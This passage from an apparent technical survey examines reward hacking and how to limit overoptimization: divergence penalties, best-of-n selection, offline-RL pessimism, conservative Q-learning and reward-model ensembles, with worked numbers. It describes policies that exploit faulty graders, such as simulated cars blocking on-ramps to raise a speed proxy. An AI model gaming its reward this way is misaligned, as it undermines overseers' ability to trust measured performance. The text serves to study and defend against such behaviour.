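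Anchoring doesn't help on hard problems, where the reference policy may produce hacks but hardly any correct answers. Suppose an accepted response earns a reward of 1 and the KL penalty, with β = 0.04, applies to the whole response. Acceptance then multiplies a response's weight by e^25, or about 72 billion. If the only accepted response is a hack that the reference policy gives once in a million tries, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives it more than 99.99% of the time.

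## Stronger divergence penalties and limits on best-of-n

The KL penalty does badly in the running example because its cost depends on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so making a rare answer hundreds of times more common is cheap. The *chi-squared divergence* squares the ratio instead. Write w(y) for the likelihood ratio of response y. Then the divergence is

D = ½ × (average of (w(y) − 1)² under the reference policy).

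Suppose a policy raises its rate of faulty answers from 0.1% to 50% and keeps the other answers in their old proportions. Its KL divergence is about 2.8 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 125. If the rate rises only to 1%, both are small (0.014 and 0.04). The gap is widest in catastrophic Goodhart, where raising the probability of an enormous score from one in a billion to 1% gives a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000.

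### The chi-squared solution

The designers now look for the policy with the highest average score minus βD. Giving response y slightly more probability gains s(y), its score, and costs β(w(y) − 1). At the best policy, this net gain must be the same for every response the policy still gives, because otherwise moving probability from one to another would help. Therefore

w(y) = (s(y) − λ)/β if the score is above λ, and 0 otherwise,

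where the threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows in a straight line above the threshold, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

| β | Good answers | Faulty answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 1.0% | 0.49 |
| 0.145 | 97% | 3.2% | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 92% | 8.5% | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 40% | −3.43 |

The best β is about 0.145, where the threshold reaches 0.3 and the ordinary answers disappear. Lowering β further only moves probability from good answers to faulty ones. The true reward at the best β is 0.64, compared with 0.432 for the best KL penalty and 0.945 for the best quantilizer.

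Unlike the quantilizer, this rule depends on the size of the false score. If faulty answers scored more than about 8 instead of 5, no β would improve on the reference policy. The grader's stated margin makes no difference, since subtracting 0.1 from every score only lowers λ by 0.1.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

As long as the policy still gives every kind of answer, its true reward equals the reference policy's plus C/β, where C is the covariance between score and true reward under the reference policy. Weakening the penalty (lowering β) therefore raises true reward at first whenever score and true reward are positively correlated.

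In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this correlation to define reward hacking. A proxy reward must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, a proxy can have enormous errors if they are rare enough under the reference policy that the correlation stays positive.

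They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

gain in true reward/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score/σ_score − √((1 − r²) × 2D)],

where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. Maximizing the right-hand side amounts to maximizing the score with a penalty on √(2D) of strength σ_score × √(1 − r²). A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

The grader in the running example ranks 99.4% of pairs correctly, but its correlation is only 0.23. With the recommended penalty, the policy gives faulty answers 3.3% of the time. Its true reward is 0.63, above the minimum of 0.54 that the bound guarantees.

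This is a useful guarantee against a confidently wrong grader, but it requires knowing the correlation r. An audit of 500 random answers has a 61% chance of finding no faulty ones. Score and true reward would then agree perfectly in that sample, so the estimated r would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero. With no penalty, the policy would be the pure maximizer, which gets a true reward of −10. If faulty answers were worth less than about −16.8, r would be negative, so the score wouldn't meet the definition and the theorem wouldn't apply.

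### Penalizing the states a policy visits

For an agent that takes many actions, small changes to each action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every decision, the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range while a penalty on differences between the two policies' actions stays small.

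They therefore penalize differences in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. Their lower bound uses this measure, and they prove that almost none of the penalties that compare only actions can give such a bound. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

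Calculating the occupancy divergence directly is infeasible in a large environment, so Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the algorithm subtracts a corresponding penalty from the reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five tasks. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

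| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as on actions |
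| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Applying the penalty to occupancy rather than actions mattered more than replacing KL with chi-squared. On the insulin task, neither divergence beat the reference policy when applied to actions, but both did well when applied to states and actions (KL reached −48.9). On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states gave the best result, −10.24. The language model improved only slightly with chi-squared, though its results varied less between runs. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and choosing it required the true reward.

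### Why best-of-n gets riskier

Best-of-n samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no training and no explicit penalty, so n alone controls how hard it optimizes. In the running example, it returns a faulty answer whenever at least one of the n responses is faulty, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | Faulty answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.43 |
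| 10 | 1.0% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.96 |

The first few draws help because they make it likely that at least one answer is good. By n = 12, where the true reward peaks at 0.82, there is a 93% chance of at least one good answer. Further draws mostly raise the chance of drawing a faulty answer, and from n = 54 best-of-n does worse than the reference policy.

Best-of-n returns any given response at most n times as often as the reference policy does, so it has the same simple guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Both rules ignore the size of a false score, and both fail when the designers allow too much selection given how common the faults are.

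### Coverage and inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how much selection a given reward model can support. They assume that rewards lie in a known range and that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on responses from the reference policy. They place no separate limit on the error of any single response.

A rare but huge overstatement can satisfy this assumption. In the running example, ε² = 0.001 × 15² = 0.225, so ε is about 0.47. This is much larger than the average overstatement of 0.015 because squaring gives large errors more weight.

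They also need *coverage*, which measures how well the reference policy already represents the ideal policy, the one the designers would like to match. It is the ratio of a response's probability under the ideal policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the ideal policy's responses. Lower is better. A policy that always gave good answers would have a coverage of 1/0.2 = 5. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any selection method and any coverage limit C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a problem on which the method falls short of the ideal policy by at least ¼ × √(C × ε²).

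For best-of-n, the paper's upper bound on the shortfall is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly as C/n, because more draws raise the chance of including a good response. The second grows as √n × ε, because more draws also expose more of the reward model's errors. This growth does occur on some problems. Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall can be on the order of ε^(2/3), which for small errors is much worse than the ε in the general limit.

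Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the chi-squared solution without training a new model:

1. Draw n responses and use their scores to estimate the threshold λ.
2. Go through a set of draws one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, (score − λ)/β.
3. Return the first accepted response, or an extra draw from the reference policy if none passes.

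Here β controls how cautious the policy is, and n only sets the computing budget. The guarantee depends on an inequality that limits the average error under the new policy to √((1 + 2D) × ε²), so bounding D also bounds the harm from errors. With β of about ε/√C and enough draws, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C × ε²), which matches the general limit. For a fixed β, extra draws can't push performance below the guaranteed level.

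The linear weights also make sampling practical. If the reward range divided by β is 20, sampling takes on the order of 20 draws, up to a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL solution in the same way could take e²⁰, or about 485 million, draws.

In the running example, however, the guarantee is too weak to be useful, because √(C × ε²) is about 1.06 and the reference policy falls only 0.57 short of always giving good answers. The recommended β also depends on the designers estimating ε accurately. Taken literally, the formula gives β = 0.21 and a true reward of 0.57. If the designers believed the grader's margin and used ε = 0.1, they would choose β = 0.045 and get a true reward of −0.03.

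That mistake does less harm to best-of-n here. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n comes close to the general limit when the ideal policy's likelihood ratio is limited for *every* response and n is proportional to the logarithm of 1/ε. The corresponding formula gives an n of 17 with the correct error, which would yield a reward of 0.80, and an n of 25 with the stated error, which would yield 0.73.

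The experimental results are also mixed. Huang and colleagues tested several small language models with four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice problems. The results here are for Mistral-7B and show percentage changes from its original accuracy.

| Problems | Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | OASST, the smallest | +4% | −12% |
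| GSM8K | ARMO-RM, the largest | +53% | +64% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | OASST | +10% | −20% |
| MATH | ARMO-RM | +91% | +102% |

Pessimism prevented the loss when the reward model was poor but gave up some of the benefit when it was good. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers reported it at its best β but ran best-of-n at a fixed, very large n. When n was well chosen, the two methods performed similarly. The researchers suspect this is because the answers were either right or wrong, which is the favourable case for best-of-n.

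### Choosing how hard to select

The practical problem is to find the peak for a particular model and task. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction won by the bidder who most overestimated the prize. It proposes *hedging*, or selecting less strongly for high reward, and describes two ways to do this. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability rising exponentially with its score. With very many draws, it approaches the KL solution and shares its weakness to a single enormous score. Best-of-Poisson runs best-of-n with a random n. If scores are first converted to ranks, it comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL trade-off.

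The HedgeTune algorithm finds the setting at which more selection stops raising the true reward. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true rewards, so it still requires audits. One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a proxy made misleading only for the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the right setting achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

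The true reward under best-of-n can turn more than once as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues also state that it can have at most one turning point for any true reward function. Suppose one answer in a million in the running example had a true reward of 20 and scored higher than the faulty ones. Average true reward would rise until about 12 draws, fall toward −10 at tens of thousands, and rise again as n approached a million. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the weaker claim that the curve can have no more turning points than average true reward has as the score rises.

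*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses only the scores to decide how cautious to be on each prompt. Its penalty can vary from KL to chi-squared. If many responses score near the maximum, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail, the method moves toward chi-squared. If high scores are rare, it moves toward KL, because they expect that finding a rare excellent response takes aggressive selection. They tested it with up to 1,024 draws on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. It avoided the decline seen with best-of-n and reached higher peaks than InferenceTimePessimism, although in some settings it only matched one of the older methods.

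A rare answer whose reward is confidently overstated can look just like a rare excellent one. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt, to see what predicts where a cap on n would help. The spread of the top scores did worse than chance, at 0.355 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their own measure, *tail calibration*, scored 0.983. It compares the true reward of the highest-scoring responses with the average for the prompt, so it requires labels. Ordinary ranking accuracy, which also requires labels, did about as well (0.972).

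Responses with scores in the top eighth had a lower average true reward than responses overall in only six of the 65 combinations, all of them on one programming task. In those six, using half the data to choose a cap on n raised correctness on the other half by about 9 percentage points compared with always using 32 draws. Across all 65, the gain was under 1 point. Gui and colleagues conclude that the failure is concentrated in a few places, which is a reason not to apply the same caution everywhere.

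The value of n at which a reward error shows up depends on where the error sits in the score ranking. In the running example, the top eighth of answers by score average 0.91, far above the overall 0.43, so the error isn't visible at that level. The top 1% average −0.1, and at n = 64 best-of-n selects from the top 1% nearly half the time. A test on 32 responses per prompt therefore can't establish that drawing 1,000 is safe.

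Gui and colleagues find that when errors are independent of quality, the difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors matters for best-of-n in much the same way as Kwa and colleagues found for KL penalties. But if bad answers have the noisiest scores, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than picking an answer at random.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A simulator predicted the result of each candidate movement and scored it for progress and safety, and the researchers introduced errors into its predictions. Across 60 test cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. However, adding candidates sometimes lowered safe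 completion. On one group of tasks near simulated human hands, it fell from 82% to 70% between 30 and 75 candidates.

Soft best-of-n helped modestly. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 7.8% to 5.2%. When the simulator misjudged the positions of objects, the gain was only about 1 point. No single setting was best for every type of error.

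Khattar and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. They applied it to saved decisions in which the simulator had predicted positions incorrectly. The selected movement was unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted no violation for any of these movements, so no filter based on its predictions could have removed them.

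## Pessimism from offline reinforcement learning

KL and chi-squared penalties charge a policy for leaving the reference policy, however strong or weak the evidence behind a particular score. Offline reinforcement learning offers a rule that works on the score itself. It lowers each score by an allowance for missing evidence, and the policy then maximizes what is left. (InferenceTimePessimism, from the previous section, applies the same idea to the policy's whole distribution.)

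### Learning without a second try

*Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains the reason for this restriction. An ordinary agent tries doubtful actions to see what happens, which is harmless in a simulator but could harm patients in a clinical trial. An offline learner can't test actions, so if it overestimates one that nobody took, no later experience corrects the mistake. A policy trained against a frozen reward model is in much the same position, because the only evidence available is the set of comparisons used to train the reward model.

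*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that picking the option with the highest average reward in the record can go badly wrong. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the record. Many other options give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and each appears only once or twice. Some of them will have given 1 on their only try, so their recorded average is 1 and one of them gets picked over the better option. For any record of at least 500 decisions, there is a problem on which this approach gets nearly 0.3 less reward on average than the best option, even though the best option accounts for about 90% of the record.

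*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this effect spurious correlation. It is the selection of lucky errors described in the first section, and here the errors come from small samples.

### The lower confidence bound

A *lower confidence bound* is an estimate minus an error bar, with the bar wide enough that the true value very probably lies above the result. The pessimistic rule chooses the policy with the highest lower bound. A short calculation in Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets*, shows why this works. Write V for a policy's true value and L for its lower bound. Then

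V(best) − V(chosen) = [V(best) − L(best)] + [L(best) − L(chosen)] + [L(chosen) − V(chosen)].

The second bracket can't be positive, because the chosen policy has the highest bound. The third can't be positive if L really is a lower bound for the chosen policy. The loss is then at most the first bracket, the amount by which the bound understates the best policy. Options that the record barely covers don't affect this limit.

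A confidently wrong grader violates the condition in italics. In the running example, the stated margin gives lower bounds of 0.9 for good answers and 4.9 for faulty ones, so the three brackets are 0.1, −4 and 14.9. They add up to 11, the full drop from 1 to −10. A valid bound would have kept the third bracket, 14.9, at or below zero.

As with the KL penalty, a margin that is the same for every answer changes nothing. Faulty answers score below good ones only if their error bar is more than 4 larger.

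### Error bars from counts

An error bar doesn't have to come from the grader. Rashidinejad and colleagues use one that depends only on how often an option appears in the record. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is

√(log(2A/δ) / (2N)),

where A is the number of options, N is the number of times the record contains this one, and δ is the accepted probability of failure.

Suppose the designers in the running example know that true rewards lie between −10 and 5. That range is 15 wide, so the bar becomes 15 times as large, or about 23.2/√N with three kinds of answer and δ = 5%. Suppose also that the labelled answers came from an older model that never gave faulty ones, so the score of 5 is pure extrapolation.

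| Kind of answer | Labels | Score | Count-based bar | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 1 | 1.16 | −0.16 |
| Ordinary | 1,600 | 0.3 | 0.58 | −0.28 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5 | 15 | −10 |

The rule picks good answers and earns 1, more than any quantilizer, KL penalty or chi-squared penalty earned on this example. It succeeds because the count-based bar reflects how much evidence there is for each kind of answer, which the grader's own margin of ±0.1 does not. An answer with no labels could be worth anything in the range, so its bar here is the full 15. The published rule penalizes such an answer more, because it also replaces the estimate with the lowest possible reward.

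Now suppose that the annotators saw faulty answers and liked them, so the score of 5 matches their labels. Among 10,000 labelled answers from the reference policy, about 10 are faulty. Their error bar is 7.3, which puts their lower bound at −2.3, so good answers still rank higher, but only because faulty ones are rare. Beyond about 29,000 labels, the faulty answers have the higher lower bound. At 100,000 labels, it is 2.7, compared with 0.8 for good answers. More data makes the pessimistic rule worse here because the error bar accounts only for sampling error, not for the annotators' mistake.

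The theorems exclude this case by assumption. Jin and colleagues require the record to be *compliant*, meaning that its rewards and outcomes come from the actual task. They call this assumption minimal, which is fair for a log of medical treatments and their results, but it is a strong one for human ratings.

Counting has another difficulty with language, where almost every response is new. A count then needs a measure of similarity. Jin and colleagues analyse a version that describes each situation and action by a list of numbers, its features φ, and sets the bar to

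β × √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where β is a scale factor and the matrix Λ adds up the features of everything in the record. The bar is wide in directions that the data rarely covers. If every option has a feature of its own, it shrinks with the count in the same way as before. But if the features recorded only length and tone, a faulty answer that reads like a good one would get the good answers' narrow bar. The proof avoids this by assuming that the expected reward is a linear function of the features, which nobody can check for answers outside the record.

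### Pessimistic value iteration and coverage

Estimating a new policy's value from recorded data is harder when a task has several steps. One method weights each recorded outcome by the ratio of its likelihood under the new policy to its likelihood under the policy that produced the data. Jiang and Xie point out that these ratios multiply across steps. If the recorded policy chose randomly between two actions, a particular sequence of 10 actions appears on average in only one run in 1,024. Learning the value of each state separately avoids this problem, because many sequences pass through the same states.

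Jin and colleagues combine this with lower bounds in *pessimistic value iteration*, which works backward from the last step:

1. Use the record to estimate each action's reward plus the value of the state it leads to.
2. Subtract the error bar.
3. Cut off any result outside the possible range.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, store that result as the state's value, and move one step earlier.

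The error bars are valid if, with high probability, they contain the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. When they do, the policy's loss is at most twice the sum of the error bars for the states and actions that the *best* policy would visit. This bound holds however poorly the record covers other states and actions. Jin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in the features, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps.

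Rashidinejad and colleagues express the same idea as *single-policy coverage*. Their coefficient C is a stricter version of the previous section's coverage. It compares the policy with the record and takes the largest likelihood ratio over all pairs of state and action, instead of the average. For a single choice with n recorded rewards between 0 and 1, the pessimistic rule loses at most

2 × √(C × log(2A/δ) / n)

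compared with the best option, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, once n is large enough. The same analysis works for any other option that the record covers.

In the running example, C is again 5 for a policy that always gives good answers, if the record comes from the reference policy. A guarantee that required coverage of every policy would have to use C = 1,000, because of the faulty answers. C describes the policy one hopes to match and, unlike the quantilizer's cap of 1/q, doesn't limit the policy that the rule returns. With 10,000 correct labels, the formula bounds the loss at about 1.5 points. This bound is loose, because the rule would choose good answers and lose nothing.

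### Conservative Q-learning

Valid error bars are hard to compute for neural networks. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing them. A Q-function estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. Ordinary training fits it to the rewards in the record. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds the term

α × (average Q for the policy's actions − average Q for the recorded actions)

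to the quantity that training minimizes. Training therefore lowers the estimates for actions that the policy favours and the record lacks, and raises them for recorded actions. If α is large enough, the policy's average estimated value is a lower bound on its true value, although the estimate for a single action may still be too high.

CQL is closely related to the chi-squared penalty. Kumar and colleagues prove that it maximizes estimated reward minus α times the average of (likelihood ratio − 1) under the policy, and that average is twice the chi-squared divergence D as the previous section defined it. Applied to the running example's scores, CQL with a given α is therefore the same as that section's penalty with β = 2α, so its best result is also 0.64, at an α of about 0.07. At that setting, CQL estimates the policy's value at 0.79, so its supposed lower bound is above the true value.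 The theorem behind the bound assumes that the recorded rewards are right.

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on a standard collection of simulated control tasks in which a score of about 100 matches an expert. On a walking task whose data mixed expert and random behaviour, CQL scored 91.1, while earlier methods and plain imitation scored at most 2.7. With data from a single policy, CQL was usually about as good as the best earlier method. They also compared each method's predicted value for its own policy with the value the policy achieved. On one hopping task, CQL's prediction was too low by 43. The prediction from a method that kept the policy close to the data was too high by 66, and the minimum of 20 networks' estimates was too high by about 24,000. These results show that pessimism can control extrapolation error in neural networks, but the rewards in these experiments were also correct,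 so the results don't show what happens when the reward in the data is wrong.

### A pessimistic reward model

Researchers have since moved the idea to reward models for language. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, add a stage called PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning) between training the reward model and training the policy. The reward model learns to minimize

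(average score of best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses) + β × (prediction error on the human comparisons).

At each update, best-of-n picks the responses that the current reward model scores highest, and the first term lowers their scores relative to those of the reference policy's responses. The second term counteracts this wherever the comparisons support a high score, but scores based on extrapolation have little such support, so they fall.

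Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarizing online posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained policy won, with its KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
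| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty becomes unnecessary, and even harmful because it excludes good policies far from the reference. For this task, the right-hand column supports the claim that the penalty is unnecessary. But the best pessimistic result beats the ordinary method with its penalty by only 0.6 points, so on this measure PET replaced the penalty without adding much. PET did better in other tests. Its summaries won 50.1% to 72.0% of direct comparisons, depending on the rival method. Best-of-64 improved from 32.0% to 39.2% with the pessimistic scores. In continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET reached 98.3% positive sentiment, against 95.0% for the best alternative.

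The film-review task is the only one of the two with a known true reward, and the model that measured sentiment also produced the training labels. That design rules out labelling error. The theory rules it out too, by assuming that the human comparisons follow the true reward and that the reward model is capable of representing it. The trained policy then does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data covers. (The bound contains a factor of (1 + e^R)² for scores between −R and R, which is over 22,000 for R = 5, so it promises little for realistic amounts of data.)

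If annotators in the running example had consistently preferred faulty answers to good ones, the second term of PET's objective would preserve the wrong score. Without a KL penalty, nothing else would stop the policy from optimizing for it.

### Curiosity in reverse

Agents are often given a bonus for novelty to encourage exploration. One way to measure novelty is to train a small network to predict the output of a fixed one. Its predictions are accurate for familiar inputs and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use this error as a penalty in best-of-n sampling instead.

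Their fixed network is the reward model's lower layers. They sample ordinary responses from the language model and train a predictor to reproduce those layers' features. To get each candidate's adjusted score, they put its reward and the predictor's error on a common scale, then subtract λ times the error from the reward. The method requires prompts but no new labels.

Yu and colleagues tested it with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 candidates per problem. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each cell gives accuracy at the best number of candidates, followed by accuracy at 512.

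| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, selection worked better without a reward model. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the problems being much harder than those the reward model was trained on. If so, the penalty reduced the reward model's error but didn't eliminate it, and the sensible weight for its scores was zero. The method can't reveal this without correct answers to check against.

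The penalty depends on a predictor that is accurate on familiar responses but inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's features about twice as accurately but gave slightly worse selections, apparently because it could also reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses. Predicting a random network's features, the usual form of the curiosity bonus, worked much worse. With 80% of the weight on the penalty and 512 candidates, it reached 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 81.0% when predicting the reward model's features.

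One example suggests that the penalty responds to unusual form. A long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format had one of the highest rewards among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom of the ranking. A short, correct solution in the usual format moved to the top. Unusual form was a good sign of a bad answer here, but a wrong answer in the usual form would get little penalty.

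Like a count, this error bar doesn't use the grader's stated confidence, and it isn't guaranteed to be wide enough. In the running example, it would need to subtract over 4 points more from faulty answers than from good ones. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, where the starting policy already hacked 39% of the time, a predictor trained on that policy's responses would learn to treat the hacks as familiar.

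### When caution excludes good answers

Pessimism penalizes unfamiliar answers however good they are. If the rarest answer in the running example were worth 5, the count-based rule in the table would still exclude it, losing 4 points. The rule can also penalize known answers too heavily. With fewer than about 1,400 labels from the reference policy, ordinary answers have the highest lower bound because there are more of them, and the policy earns 0.3, less than the reference policy's 0.43.

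Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this behaviour is general. As the penalty grows, the rule ends up picking whichever option is most common in the record. This works very well if the best option makes up more than half of the record, because the expected loss then falls exponentially as the record grows. Otherwise it fails, and they prove that for a single repeated choice no one penalty setting is best in both cases. When the right action depends on the situation, though, the pessimistic rule is close to optimal for every mixture of good and bad data.

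CQL has a similar weakness. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's performance on two simulated robots fell as the share of random behaviour in the data rose. This fits the chi-squared result, because a penalty for departing from the data is less useful when most of the recorded behaviour is poor. The paper's formula for the gap between estimated and true value caps the gap at a chosen tolerance.

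Other replies try to make the allowance smaller while keeping it valid. Kumar and colleagues bound only the policy's average value. On the hopping task, their estimate was too low by 43, while a version that bounded every action separately was too low by 151. Li and colleagues show that the shape of the set of plausible reward functions matters, and that limiting the error in each transformed coordinate separately gives a guarantee at least as good as the usual round set does, up to logarithmic factors. Yu and colleagues object that InferenceTimePessimism treats all unusual responses alike, whereas their penalty can distinguish between them. These methods reduce unnecessary caution about answers on which the data provides some information, but none can recognize a brilliant answer of a kind that the data doesn't contain.

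Unlike a strictly offline learner, developers can usually buy more labels or let the policy ask a person (the subject of a later section). Starting from the 2,000 labels in the table, 21 correct labels for the rarest kind of answer would be enough for the count-based rule to accept it if it really were worth 5. Finding 21 such answers by random sampling would take about 21,000 draws from the reference policy, which is another reason to aim audits at high-scoring answers. But if the annotators share the grader's mistake, 21 labels would also be enough for the rule to accept the faulty answers.

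## Disagreement among reward models as a warning sign

A count-based error bar depends on counting similar answers, which is hard to do with language. Another way is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, on the same comparisons and see how far apart their scores are. The models should agree where the comparisons determine how good an answer is. Elsewhere each model has to extrapolate, and if they extrapolate differently, the spread of their scores shows that the evidence is thin. Subtracting an allowance for the spread gives a lower confidence bound like those in the previous section.

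### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores of several reward models into one reward:

- mean: the average score
- worst case: the lowest score
- variance penalty: the average score − λ × (variance of the scores)

Suppose the running example has five reward models. They all score good answers at 1 and ordinary ones at 0.3, but they score faulty answers at 14, 8, 5, 2 and −4. The mean score for faulty answers is 5, so a policy that maximizes the mean still gives them and earns −10. Their worst-case score is −4, so a policy that maximizes the worst case gives good answers instead. Their variance is 36, so a policy that uses the variance penalty also gives good answers for any λ above 1/9. But if all five models score faulty answers at 5, all three rules score them at 5, and the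 policy earns −10 whichever rule it uses.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined score = −β × log(average of exp(−score/β)).

The formula describes an imagined adversary who shifts weight toward the lowest scores, subject to a penalty scaled by β. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the worst case. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to a shortcut, the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The five scores above aren't normally distributed, so the two versions differ. With β = 1, the full formula scores faulty answers at −2.4, while the shortcut scores them at −13, lower than any of the five models did. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles. They also warn that a variance estimated from five models has a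 typical error of about 71%, and that penalizing variance helps only if it tracks the models' real uncertainty.

A policy can also hedge by dividing its probability among the behaviours that different reward models rate highest. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that did this in a simple demonstration, in proportion to each reward function's weight. With an ensemble of noisy judges on mathematics problems, the method was more robust than pessimistic rules. Hedging is riskier when the behaviour one model rates highest is very bad. For example, four of five equally weighted models might rate good answers highest, while the fifth rates faulty ones highest. If a good answer is worth 1 and a faulty one −10, the policy would earn 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average.

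### Early successes

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large reward model supplies the true reward. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Their five reward models started from the same pretrained language model and were trained on the same data, differing only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data.

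With best-of-n and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither the worst-case rule nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization. Averaging the reward models' scores did when labels were flipped. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its performance.

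*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) includes a small experiment that shows why even plainly averaging reward models can help. An agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, so the training data rarely covered the outer one. Single reward networks sometimes gave falsely high rewards in the outer room, and some new agents trained on those networks earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks lowered these false rewards, and every new agent trained on the average did at least as well as the agent that had collected the data.

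These experiments contain extrapolation error and, in the first case, random label noise. Neither contains a mistake that the annotators made consistently.

### Hacks that every model approved

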